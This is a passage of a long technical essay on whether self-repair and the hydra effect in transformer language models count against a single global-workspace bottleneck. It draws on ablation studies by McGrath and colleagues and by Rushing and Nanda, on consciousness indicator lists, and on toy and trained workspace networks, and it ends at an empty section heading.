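# Self-repair and the hydra effect as evidence against a single bottleneck in transformers

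## How a transformer reaches its answer, and what a workspace bottleneck is

Researchers have observed self-repair in large language models. When an experimenter removes one part of a model mid-computation, later parts often change what they contribute, and the answer is affected less than the size of the lost contribution would suggest. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named the layer-sized version after the monster of Greek myth because other attention heads become more important when one set is removed. They concede that the comparison is loose, since sometimes only a single head becomes more important.

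Global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness from psychology and neuroscience, holds that a brain consists of many specialised processes working in parallel, plus one small shared store whose contents become available to all of them at once. Since 2023 researchers have used the theory as part of a checklist for AI systems. One item on the checklist is a bottleneck, a limited-capacity stage that content must pass through before it becomes generally available. A language model whose later parts compensate when earlier ones are removed seems to lack such a stage, but whether it actually does depends on what the removal experiments measure and on what the theory requires.

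### From tokens to logits

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, computes a score, called a logit, for each token that might come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Given the prompt "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which is similar to those McGrath and colleagues used, a model that has learned the fact gives "baseball" the highest logit.

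Between the prompt and that logit, the model holds a long list of numbers, a vector, at each token position. The vector starts out as an encoding of the token itself. Each layer then adds two things to it. An attention layer, which consists of several attention heads, brings in information from earlier positions; this is how "Honus Wagner" can influence what happens at the word "of". An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position without regard to the others. In the notation of McGrath and colleagues, the vector at position $t$ after layer $l$ is

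$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l,$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention layer and $m$ that of the MLP layer. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer computes its additions from what earlier layers have left there, and it can only add. If a later layer is to get rid of something an earlier one put in, it has to add the negative.

A component is anything that adds its own output to the residual stream. It can be a whole attention layer, one head within it, an MLP layer or a single neuron, depending on how finely the researcher divides the model. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also count the initial encoding of the token. The residual stream vector at the end of the last layer is the sum of the component outputs, $r = \sum_i C^i$, whichever division the researcher chooses.

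Two steps remain. First the model normalizes the vector, which means rescaling it by its own size. In the variant called RMSNorm, the size is the root mean square of the entries,

$$\sigma(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j^2},$$

with $d$ the number of entries; the older LayerNorm does nearly the same after subtracting the mean. Then the model multiplies the result by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. If one folds the fixed weights of the normalization into those rows, and leaves out a constant that some models add, the logit of a token $y$ comes to

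$$\text{logit}_y = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i w_y \cdot C^i .$$

Here $w_y$ is the direction in the residual stream for token $y$, the dot product is the amount that component $i$ adds along this direction, and $S$ is the scale factor from the normalization. Suppose only three components matter for "baseball", they add 6, 3 and −1 along its direction, and $S$ is 2. The logit is then (6 + 3 − 1)/2 = 4.

The order of the terms does not affect the sum. A push towards "baseball" from the fifth layer counts the same at the end as an equal push from the twenty-fifth, provided that nothing in between cancels the earlier one. The terms share only the scale factor, which depends on the whole vector, so changing one component slightly alters the weight of all the others. McGrath and colleagues held this factor at its value in the undamaged run so that the contributions would add up cleanly. They also subtracted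 the average logit over the vocabulary from every logit, as did Rushing and Nanda, because raising all logits equally changes no probability.

### Removing a part and measuring what is lost

A component's direct effect is its own term in the sum, $w_y \cdot C^i / S$, and is one measure of how much the component matters. In the toy example, the three direct effects are 3, 1.5 and −0.5. They can be computed from one ordinary run of the model without any intervention, but they leave out a component's influence on later components. A head in an early layer may add nothing in the direction of "baseball" and still be indispensable, because a later head depends on its output to find the right athlete.

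To catch that second kind of contribution, researchers damage the model and look at the result. An ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative and lets the computation run on from there. There are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a batch of text.
- Resample ablation puts in the output that the same component produced on a different piece of text. The experimenter runs the model on the other text, stores the output, runs the model on the original text and swaps in the stored vector when the computation reaches that component.

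The choice of replacement matters because an all-zero output can substantially change the overall size of the residual stream, and with it the scale factor applied to every other contribution. A resampled output is one the component does produce, though any single sample reflects quirks of its source text. McGrath and colleagues took replacements from 15 alternative prompts. Averaged over these, the ablated layer's own contribution fell to about zero, but the results of single replacements varied widely around that average.

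The total effect of an ablation is the change in the logit when every later component is free to respond. McGrath and colleagues distinguish it from the direct effect using causal graphs, in which arrows run from each part of the computation to the parts that depend on it. The total effect includes changes that reach the output along any path, while the direct effect includes only the change along the path straight to the output, and the indirect effect is whatever arrives by other paths.

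One would expect the total loss to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation takes away a component's own contribution and may also spoil the input of components that relied on it. Self-repair is the name for what happens when the logit falls by less than that. Rushing and Nanda define it for an attention head as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

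where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the logit after the ablation minus the logit before it, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. A resampled output comes from unrelated text and so has a direct effect close to zero on the token in question. The head therefore loses roughly all of its direct effect, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is about equal to the original value with the sign reversed.

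In their worked example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct next token. When they remove the head, the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so changes elsewhere in the model offset three fifths of the expected loss. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows apply the same formula to invented numbers.

| Direct effect of the head | Change in the logit | Self-repair | What happened |
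|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Later changes offset part of the loss |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No compensation |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the token scores higher than before |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 | Later components did worse without the head |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Compensation for a head that had lowered the logit |

The numbers in the last two rows are both negative but have opposite meanings, so they can't be interpreted without the sign of the direct effect. When a head with a positive direct effect shows negative self-repair, Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and don't count it as repair.

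The formula gives the net sum of all changes after the ablation, including the change in the scale factor, so it does not show which component changed or why. The same 0.3 can come from a second head that starts to supply the missing answer or from a layer that stops subtracting from it. The two papers' figures are also not directly comparable, because Rushing and Nanda track the token that actually comes next in the text, while McGrath and colleagues track the token the undamaged model ranks highest.

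### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in his 1988 book *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed it into a hypothesis about brain circuits, called the global neuronal workspace. The standard reference is Dehaene and Naccache's 2001 paper *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Consciousness*. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) restates the theory, starting from Baars's intuition that the brain is a collection of specialised and largely independent processors for functions such as vision, language and motor control. Each processor is fast and closed off from the rest. In this account, conscious processing consists of selecting one piece of information for a time and broadcasting it to all the processors, so that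 any of them can act on it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, contrast a workspace architecture with a pairwise one, in which modules pass messages directly to one another without a shared space. They describe the workspace as working through uptake, which determines what enters, then processing of those contents, and broadcast back to the modules. The modules run in parallel and together can handle a practically unlimited amount of information. The workspace is serial, and because it is also small, information has to compete to enter it.

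Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use Baars's books to trace his account of how signals compete to enter the workspace. Signals from different modules arrive with different levels of activation, and modules can together boost one signal. Even a highly activated content fades unless the modules that receive the broadcast return positive feedback. Attention can push a content in and help to hold it there, though an urgent signal from an unattended source may still get in. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main illustration is binocular rivalry, in which a person who is shown a different picture in each eye sees the two alternate rather than blend.

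The brain-circuit version also describes what happens when content enters the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache write that when a stimulus crosses the threshold of awareness, activity changes abruptly after about 250 milliseconds, amplifies itself and settles into a sustained state across the prefrontal cortex and many connected areas. They call this ignition. A stimulus below the threshold sets off only a local wave that soon dies away. When a stimulus is exactly at the threshold, responses to it can fall into two separate groups across trials, with few in between. Ignition is also exclusive, meaning that the neurons that code for the winning content fire together while the rest of the workspace is silent. A gradual rise in which several contents grow together would not count as ignition.

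The required size of the workspace is less settled. Dehaene and Naccache describe it as a bottleneck that can attend to one representation at a time, and cite people who fail to notice someone dressed as a gorilla while absorbed in another task. In the same text, they give three or four items as the usual estimate for human working memory. The theory doesn't fix a number to look for in a machine, but it does predict interference, in which the presence of one content delays or blocks another.

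### The workspace as a checklist

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, derived "indicator properties" from several scientific theories of consciousness and phrased them in computational terms, so that one could check an AI system against them. Jonathan Simon and Robert Long, two of the 19 authors, explain the use of the list in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (2023): the authors do not choose between the theories, and the more indicators a system satisfies, the more confident one may be that it is conscious. Four indicators come from workspace theory. In the version that *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) reproduces, they amount to this:

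- GWT-1 asks for several specialised systems, or modules, that can operate in parallel.
- GWT-2 asks for a workspace that can hold only a limited amount, so that information has to pass through a bottleneck, and for selective attention to choose what gets in.
- GWT-3 asks for global broadcast, so that information in the workspace is available to all modules.
- GWT-4 asks for attention that depends on the system's current state, which allows the workspace to query modules one after another in a complex task.

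GWT-2, the indicator that self-repair might undermine, requires a store too small to hold all the available contents and a mechanism that selects which ones enter. Limited capacity alone is not enough, because a pipe that lets through whatever arrives first also has limited capacity but does no selecting.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long give a slightly reworded version of the conditions in their part of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The bottleneck condition is almost unchanged, but the fourth now explicitly requires that what enters the workspace next depend on what it currently holds. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, object that the 2023 list and a 2025 successor rest on computational functionalism, the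 view that consciousness is a matter of carrying out the right computations. That objection bears on whether a workspace would make a machine conscious. We can ask whether a given transformer has a bottleneck without resolving that dispute, because the answer depends on the transformer's architecture.

The 2023 report considered whether the residual stream, the obvious candidate for a shared space in a transformer, is a global workspace, and concluded that it is not. Simon and Long summarise the reasoning as two cases. If each module sits within particular layers, broadcast fails, because what a late layer adds can't reach an earlier one in the same pass. If modules spread over many layers, they can't be told apart from the stream that is supposed to connect them, and GWT-1 fails. The reasoning in that summary doesn't rely on GWT-2, so it leaves open whether something narrower inside the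 stream might act as a bottleneck.

Broadcast and a bottleneck also don't have to occur together. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers doubts that an AI system would need a limited workspace to be conscious. He argues that brains need a selective clearing-house to keep their parts from being overloaded, whereas a system with more capacity might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems without one. He also notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues see the bottleneck as a way to get some of the functions of slow, deliberate reasoning.

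Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish between a privileged set, a privileged stream and a workspace. In a privileged set, representations are available for report and reasoning, but each through its own mechanism and with little influence on the others. In a privileged stream, the representations share mechanisms, such as a common limit on how many can be active and a competition for entry that the current contents influence. A full workspace is a privileged stream that also connects a collection of modules and sends the same information to each. Only a privileged stream or a workspace has anything that should be called a single bottleneck.

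### Reaching the output and being available

In a transformer, a piece of information reaches the output if it changes the logit of the next token. Global access is different in that many processes can use the information for whatever task comes up. The philosopher Ned Block, who distinguished this kind of access from subjective experience in 1995, described it as availability for free use in reasoning and for the rational control of action, including speech.

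Either property can occur without the other. The MLP in a transformer's last layer may add strongly in the direction of "baseball" and so decide the token, but only the normalization and the final matrix come after it, so no other component can use its output in that pass. Language models also keep a running count of the characters in a line because it helps them predict the line break. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed that a set of representations called the J-space is a workspace in language models. In experiments, the count was outside the J-space unless the task called for it. Similarly, Dehaene and Naccache mention visual illusions that distort what a person sees and reports without necessarily distorting the person's hand movements, so visual information can guide an action even when the person cannot report that information correctly.

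Information may also be available for many uses without affecting the next token. A person can keep a telephone number in mind while talking about the weather, and perhaps a model can do something similar when told to think of one thing while copying out a sentence about another. The direct effect, the total effect and self-repair are all measured on the logit of one token at one position. A self-repair of 0.3 measures how much of the push towards "baseball" came back after a head was removed, and it would be the same whether one later component or five hundred had access to the athlete's sport.

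## What a single bottleneck predicts when parts are removed

McGrath and colleagues do not discuss workspaces in their paper on the hydra effect, but results like theirs invite an argument against finding one in a transformer:

1. If a single stage controls what becomes accessible, then removing that stage removes access.
2. Removing any one head or layer from a language model often costs the answer little.
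3. So no head or layer is a stage of that kind.
4. If a transformer had a single bottleneck, it would be a head or a layer.
5. So a transformer has no single bottleneck.

The word "often" makes premise 2 too weak to rule out a bottleneck. There only has to be one somewhere, so a thousand harmless removals don't refute the claim if the next one disables the model. Some removals do cause a lot of damage. McGrath and colleagues found large total effects for early layers that had almost no direct effect. But a disabling removal doesn't establish a bottleneck either, since an early layer can be indispensable without selecting anything.

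The bigger problems are in premises 1 and 4, and a small example brings them out.

### Three routes and one gate

Suppose a network must output the answer "baseball". Three interchangeable routes carry the answer from the prompt to one common stage, the gate. The gate adds 4 to the "baseball" logit if at least one route works, and 0 otherwise. An experimenter can remove any one or two routes and the logit stays at 4, but removing the gate takes it to 0. An experimenter who removed only one route at a time would see no sign of a bottleneck, even though all three routes pass through the gate.

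Two variants of the network have a separate path from the prompt to the output. In the "constant bypass" version, the gate adds 3 and the separate path always adds 1. In the "standby bypass" version, the gate adds 4 as before, and the separate path adds 3 only when the gate adds nothing. The table gives the logit of "baseball" in each case.

| Removed part | Gate only | Constant bypass | Standby bypass |
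|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One route | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All three routes | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| The gate | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Removing a single route has the same visible effect in all three networks, so redundant routes are compatible with a single bottleneck. Only a path around the bottleneck is evidence against it.

The two bypass networks also differ in self-repair, as calculated with Rushing and Nanda's formula. With the constant bypass, part of the answer always goes around the gate. The gate has a direct effect of 3 and removing it lowers the logit by 3, so self-repair is 0. With the standby bypass, the gate has a direct effect of 4 and removing it lowers the logit by 1, so self-repair is 3, even though the whole answer goes through the gate until it is removed.

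So is the gate in the standby network a single bottleneck? It depends on what "controls" means in premise 1. If it means that content has no other way through, the standby path refutes the claim. If it means that all content does pass through the gate while the network is working normally, the claim survives. McGrath and colleagues describe a toy model of self-repair with the same structure. Its output is $y = x + f(x,u)$, where $x$ normally carries the input $u$, and

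$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Setting $x$ to zero leaves the output at $u$, but in the undamaged model $x$ supplies all of that output. I think the second reading of "controls" is closer to what workspace theory needs, because the theory is about how content becomes available in a working system. On that reading, the output's survival after damage is weaker evidence against a single bottleneck than it first appears.

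### The same question in trained networks

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, trained small networks that come close to these examples. Their main models have 6.9 million parameters and four modules. One module can read only records of who holds which object, and another only records of where each person is. The modules are connected only through a shared workspace. They compete to write to it, and it sends its contents to all of them. To answer "Where is the football?", the network has to combine the holder's name from one module with that person's location from the other.

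He and Wu then switched the workspace off. Accuracy fell by 69 to 78 percentage points on questions that needed both modules, and by at most 2.3 points on questions that one module could answer alone. If they had asked only one-module questions, the workspace would have looked dispensable even though nothing could bypass it. The experiments on language models may have the same problem. Completing "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" may be routine recall that needs no exchange between specialised parts, in which case a model could lose its workspace and still output "baseball".

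With their workspace off, the models got 21 to 27% of the two-module questions right, but a guesser with access only to the answering module's own records could have got 46 to 53%. Part of the large losses therefore came from how the models had learned to rely on the workspace, rather than from losing information that only the workspace could supply.

He and Wu also built a standby case by adding a second route between the two memory modules. They zeroed the workspace on half of the training examples so that the network learned to manage with either route. The two models trained this way lost only 22 and 6 answers out of 512 when the workspace was zeroed, so it would have looked nearly useless in an ablation study.

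A different test showed that the two-route models were using a workspace, even though they could also do without it. Suppose one story puts Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital, and a second gives Bill the football and puts him in the kitchen. With such a pair, He and Wu ran the network on the first story but replaced the first module's message with the one it had written for the second. If the other module doesn't use the message, the network answers "room". If it only passes on the second story's answer, the network answers "kitchen". The network answers "hospital" only if the module takes the name Bill from the message and looks him up in its own records. In the two-route models, the swap produced this combined answer in 76 and 134 cases, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same strength.

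He and Wu also trained another kind of network, in which a single module could read all the records. With its workspace zeroed, this network got 31 fewer of 2,048 answers right, about as small a share as in the two-route models, but swapping messages changed none of its 2,048 outputs. A small loss after ablation is therefore consistent both with a workspace that is in use alongside a spare route and with a workspace that does almost nothing.

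The swap test detects whether modules use a message but gives little evidence about whether anything selected it, so it doesn't establish a bottleneck in the full sense of GWT-2. He and Wu got the same pattern when they fixed the mixing weights so that the modules no longer competed for entry.

### What skip connections already guarantee

No head or layer in a transformer is placed like the gate in the example, because the residual stream provides a path around each one, called a skip connection. Whatever a head in the fifth layer adds can therefore reach the output without going through any later head or MLP. The head's direct effect is how much it changes the output through this path.

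The consequences of this wiring were visible in image classifiers before anyone studied self-repair in language models. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, wrote out what a network with skip connections computes. With two blocks $f_1$ and $f_2$ and input $y_0$, the output is

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big).$$

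With two residual blocks, a signal can go through both, either one alone, or neither, which makes four paths. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$, and deleting one block leaves half of them.

They compared a 54-block network with skip connections to VGG, an older design in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output. Deleting any layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, but deleting a block from the other network made no noticeable difference, except for modest drops in accuracy at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. When they deleted ten blocks at random, about one path in a thousand remained, yet the error rate was still only around 0.2. When they reordered the blocks, the error rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling.

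Every layer of VGG satisfies premise 1, since all content goes through each layer and removing any one breaks the network. That doesn't make any of them a workspace, because none has to select among contents, so premise 1 is at best a necessary condition for being a workspace.

With skip connections alone, the other components would contribute as much as before, so the logit would fall only by the lost component's direct effect. In the earlier example, with contributions of 6, 3 and −1 and a scale factor of 2, removing the first component would lower the logit from 4 to (3 − 1)/2 = 1. McGrath and colleagues found that later changes restored roughly 70% of the loss in the middle layers of their model. At that rate, self-repair would restore 2.1 of the lost 3 here, raising the logit from 1 to 3.1.

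We can infer from the additional 2.1 that the output of later components depends on what the removed one had written, but not whether they have their own path to the athlete's sport, as in the standby network, or have merely stopped subtracting from "baseball". McGrath and colleagues also left open whether the compensating layer replaces only the lost contribution to the logit or also the information that other layers would have used. The second possibility matters more for the workspace question, and they thought that testing it would require experiments with several ablations at once.

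If an attention layer were the stage that broadcasts information to the rest of the model, removing it should disturb many later layers. In the example runs from McGrath and colleagues, one later attention layer compensated for the removal, but the others promoted the answer almost exactly as strongly as before. I think this is some evidence against the removed layer being a broadcaster. The evidence is limited because a layer can lose information without changing how strongly it promotes one token, a reservation McGrath and colleagues also make.

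Premise 1 can also fail because it assumes that content must pass through the gate, when a component can also control access by subtracting content. In McGrath and colleagues' toy model of erasure, a second component adds $-x$ to a contribution of $x$, so nothing reaches the output even though the path is open. A selective stage that worked this way would cancel all the contents except one. Removing it would let more through, so an experimenter looking for a loss of access would miss it.

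### Three things that "bottleneck" may name

Premise 4 assumes that the bottleneck would be a single component. Ablating one head or layer tests for this kind of bottleneck, and the open paths around each component also count against it. But a transformer has two other possible bottlenecks, which single ablations barely test.

One stage that content cannot avoid is the whole residual stream at a given depth. After the twelfth layer, for example, the vectors at all token positions contain all the information about the prompt that later layers can use, because the skip connections are part of the stream and do not bypass it. Replacing all of these vectors with vectors from another prompt makes the output about that other prompt. The heads before this stage are like the three routes in the example, since removing a head changes one of many contributions to the stream but leaves the stream in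 place.

The other candidate is a restricted format within the stream, a limited set of directions that many components write to and many read from. The J-space is one such proposal. Dehaene and Naccache point out that it consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else. Testing a format requires removing the directions themselves, whichever component wrote to them. If a backup head takes over from a lost one by writing the same content in the same format, self-repair has occurred, but the content has still gone through the bottleneck.

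### Does the residual stream have limited capacity?

The residual stream meets one requirement for a bottleneck, since all content must pass through it. Accounts disagree, or at least differ in emphasis, on whether it also has limited capacity in the sense of workspace theory. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) follows a 2021 account by Elhage and colleagues in describing the stream as a communication channel that components in different layers share. This description doesn't specify how much the channel can carry.

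In a passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, Butlin and colleagues set a relative standard: the workspace must have less capacity than the modules that feed it have combined. A small workspace lets modules share information efficiently and forces the system to learn compact representations. They contrast this with transformers, whose pairwise interactions need more computation as the system grows.

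One could apply their standard to the residual stream and reach the opposite conclusion, because the stream has far fewer dimensions than what feeds it. An MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and dozens of these layers write to the same stream.

I don't think the count settles much, because the number of entries in a vector doesn't determine how many contents it can hold. Dehaene and Naccache note that language models superpose concepts, and that many concepts can share the same dimensions without interfering if only a few are active at a time. Workspace theory predicts that contents interfere with each other, so Dehaene and Naccache would not consider a narrow channel without such interference a bottleneck, though an engineer would.

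Chandaria and colleagues argue that the attention mechanism has no bottleneck. It computes the relevance of every token to every other in parallel, so representations do not compete for a scarce resource and the model is not forced to select among them. They qualify this in light of the J-space, because a model's architecture does not determine how it organises its computation. They consider a privileged set of representations well supported by the evidence, but a single unified stream much less so.

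These arguments all rest on the architecture or the J-space. Measuring the capacity of the residual stream itself would require adding more and more separate contents to it and seeing when they begin to displace each other.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini question whether a workspace needs a limited capacity at all. They imagine a person whose working memory grows from seven items to ten thousand. They say this person would still be conscious, and would be conscious of vastly more. They conclude that Butlin and colleagues were wrong to require a limited capacity, and they note that two other published lists of conditions for a workspace include no such limit. If they are right, the argument from self-repair could prove that a system has no bottleneck without ruling out that it has a workspace.

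Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's position has a drawback, because the first benefit they list for a workspace is that its bottleneck forces a system to rank information by importance. A workspace with room for everything would need some other reason to rank. They think attention could do the ranking in a workspace of any size. They may be right, but then the selection happens for a reason other than scarcity, and finding it would take other experiments.

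### The argument from prefrontal damage

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, which has a prominent role in the brain-circuit version of workspace theory. In *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back of the Cerebral Cortex?* (2017), Melanie Boly and colleagues argued against that role, partly because conscious perception can survive extensive prefrontal damage. Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau replied the same year in *Should a Few Null Findings Falsify Prefrontal Theories of Conscious Perception?*, appealing to incomplete lesions, redundancy in the remaining tissue, and the brain's ability to compensate.

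The workspace theorists' description of the circuit is compatible with such a reply. In their 2026 commentary, Dehaene and Naccache describe a network of neurons with long-range connections, spread throughout the brain and denser in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. On this description, a patient who has lost much of the prefrontal cortex has lost only part of the workspace. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Baars and colleagues, who similarly call the workspace a "functional hub" that cannot be limited to one anatomical location. The distinction between a component and a format therefore applies to brains too.

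Only the reply's appeal to redundancy carries over to transformers unchanged. The appeal to incomplete lesions does not carry over, at least for a single head, because the experimenter replaces the head's entire output. As McGrath and colleagues stress, researchers also know the network's full causal structure and can read every variable in it. The appeal to compensation carries over in a changed form. A brain can reorganise in the months after an injury, but a model's weights stay fixed during the experiment, so whatever compensates must have been in the network before the damage and must respond within the same forward pass.

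If replies of this kind explain every case of survival as redundancy or compensation, no lesion could ever count as evidence against a workspace. A defender of the theory should therefore say in advance which removal would disable the workspace. This is hard to do for a brain and harder to test, because no patient has lost all the long-range neurons and nothing else. In a transformer, one can specify a set of directions, remove it at every layer, and check whether tasks that need flexible sharing fail while routine tasks still work.

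### A workspace outside the transformer

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also look for the workspace elsewhere, in language agents, which place a language model inside a larger program, for example one with a memory and a planning routine. They argue that existing language agents nearly meet the conditions of workspace theory, and that simple changes to the architecture would let them meet those conditions fully.

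If the workspace belongs to the agent and the transformer is only one of its parts, removing an attention head damages only that part. The transformer may perform worse, and self-repair may limit the harm, but we can't learn from either outcome how the agent's modules exchange information. A transformer with no bottleneck at any layer could still be part of an agent that has one. Testing for a bottleneck in the agent would mean cutting off or overwriting the store its modules share and seeing which abilities the agent loses.

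## How much of the output survives the loss of one layer or head

The argument against a single bottleneck relies on the premise that removing a head or layer often does little damage to the model's answer. Experiments have to establish how often this happens and how small the damage is. McGrath and colleagues came to the subject while trying to automate ablation studies with an algorithm that repeatedly removes components and ranks them by how much damage their removal does. The ranking is useful only if the damage reflects what a component does in the intact model, and in their experiments it often did not.

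### Replacing one layer at a time

"The Hydra Effect" used a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, built to the same recipe as DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla. Its 1,209 prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements for testing methods that edit a model's knowledge. Each prompt gave the subject and relation of a statement and left the model to supply the rest.

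For each layer and prompt, they first compared the direct effect with the total effect. In most cases the direct effect was larger, and outside the late layers the two measures correlated poorly. To find out where the missing loss had gone, they used a three-step procedure:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer on the top-ranked token.
2. Run it again with one layer's output replaced by that layer's output on a different prompt, and let all later layers respond.
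3. Record the direct effects a second time. The replacement can't affect earlier layers, so any difference in a later layer is a response to it.

The sum of those differences is the compensatory effect,

$$\text{CE} = \sum_{l} \left(\text{DE}_l^{\text{ablated}} - \text{DE}_l\right),$$

where $l$ runs over all the attention and MLP layers after the replaced one.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues replaced attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then promoted the answer much more strongly, and many of the later MLP layers pushed the answer's logit down less than before. McGrath and colleagues called such examples largely anecdotal, so they repeated the procedure for every layer on all 1,209 prompts.

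For each layer, *The Hydra Effect* fits a straight line relating the compensatory effect on a prompt to the layer's direct effect on the same prompt. The slope measures how much of a lost contribution comes back, and the share of variance explained measures how predictable the compensation is from one prompt to the next. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance. The slope was below 1 at every layer after the thirteenth, so compensation at those layers was incomplete. It was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

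The results varied with depth. Early layers affect the output almost entirely through later layers, so they had almost no direct effect for those layers to restore. A very late layer has few layers after it that could compensate, and the loss from replacing one roughly equaled its direct effect.

The type of response also depended on which layer was replaced. Changes in later attention layers played a considerably larger part when McGrath and colleagues replaced a fairly early layer. By layer 22 the MLP layers' response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers subtracting less from the answer. The most predictable compensation in the model therefore involved hardly any of the growth in other attention layers that the name "hydra" suggests. The 70% figure combines this reduced subtraction with growth in other layers, so it overstates how much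 of the answer came through a second path.

### Dropout and other explanations

The researchers who found backup heads in the language model GPT-2 Small in 2022 had suggested that dropout might be the cause. Dropout is a training method that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. Stochastic depth, a similar method, skips whole layers at random. Either could plausibly teach a model to develop backup components. He and Wu's small two-route networks learned to manage without their workspace in this way, because training zeroed it half the time.

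McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout or stochastic depth and still compensated, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair. Dropout might still strengthen the effect in models that use it, but testing this would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

Self-repair is puzzling in models trained without dropout. A model in normal use never loses a layer, so any capacity used to compensate for a missing one seems wasted. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes during training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors, might occasionally break a component, causing a kind of "natural dropout". A network that could compensate for the broken component would then do better. They emphasise that this is conjecture. One could test it by searching saved training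 checkpoints for components that suddenly stop working and checking whether compensation grows afterwards.

Rushing and Nanda discuss an explanation of self-repair that doesn't require the repair to be useful. According to the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. Several heads in different layers may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name, and normally the earliest does it. If an experimenter removes that head, a later head does the job instead, because the stream it reads still contains the error. On this account, the later head would respond the same way to any prompt on which the first head hadn't acted, and self-repair is a by-product of how the model ordinarily divides work. Rushing and Nanda call the hypothesis speculative and describe much evidence against it,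 including circuits in which heads have specialised roles that other layers can't easily duplicate.

### Single heads on ordinary text

A whole layer is a large part of a model to remove, and simple factual sentences are a narrow sample of the text a language model processes. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed single attention heads while the model ran on ordinary text. They mainly tested Pythia-1B, an open model, on a million tokens from The Pile, the text collection it was trained on. They also tested other sizes of Pythia, two versions of GPT-2, and Llama-7B, using fewer tokens for some models.

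Each head matters for only a small share of tokens, so its direct effect averaged over all text is close to zero and mostly reflects noise. When comparing models, Rushing and Nanda therefore measured self-repair only on the 2% of tokens where a head had its highest direct effect. They found it for many heads in the later layers of all the models. It was incomplete on average, so removing a head usually made predictions slightly but noticeably worse. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some self-repair. No attention or MLP layer reads their output, and the repair comes from the final normalization.

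Removing single heads did not give cleaner results than removing entire layers, although Rushing and Nanda had suspected it would because removing a layer was too drastic. For four heads in Pythia-410M, they plotted the direct effect on each of 5,000 tokens against the change in the logit when the head was removed. Two of the heads showed repair on average, but the amount varied enormously by token, from far less than the loss to so much more that the correct token scored higher without the head. For the other two, the direct effect was a poor predictor of what removal would do. One of these had large direct effects, which Rushing and Nanda take as a sign that repair may nearly cancel its loss.

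These results count against any simple rule, and Rushing and Nanda say that a claim such as "late heads are repaired by 70%" is plainly false. They also had difficulty expressing repair as a percentage, because dividing by a head's direct effect on a token produces enormous values when that effect is close to zero, and these values dominate any average. They therefore limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 and advised readers to treat the resulting estimates as rough.

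Noise in self-repair weakens the premise in the argument against a bottleneck. A head can look dispensable on average and still determine the output on particular tokens, because overcorrection on some tokens can offset uncompensated losses on others when the effect is averaged over a million tokens. But because repair is incomplete, ablation can still detect a very important component. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large reduction in the measured damage usually leaves them at the top of the list. Self-repair would have to be almost perfect to hide a head that acted as a bottleneck.

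### Deleting and swapping whole layers

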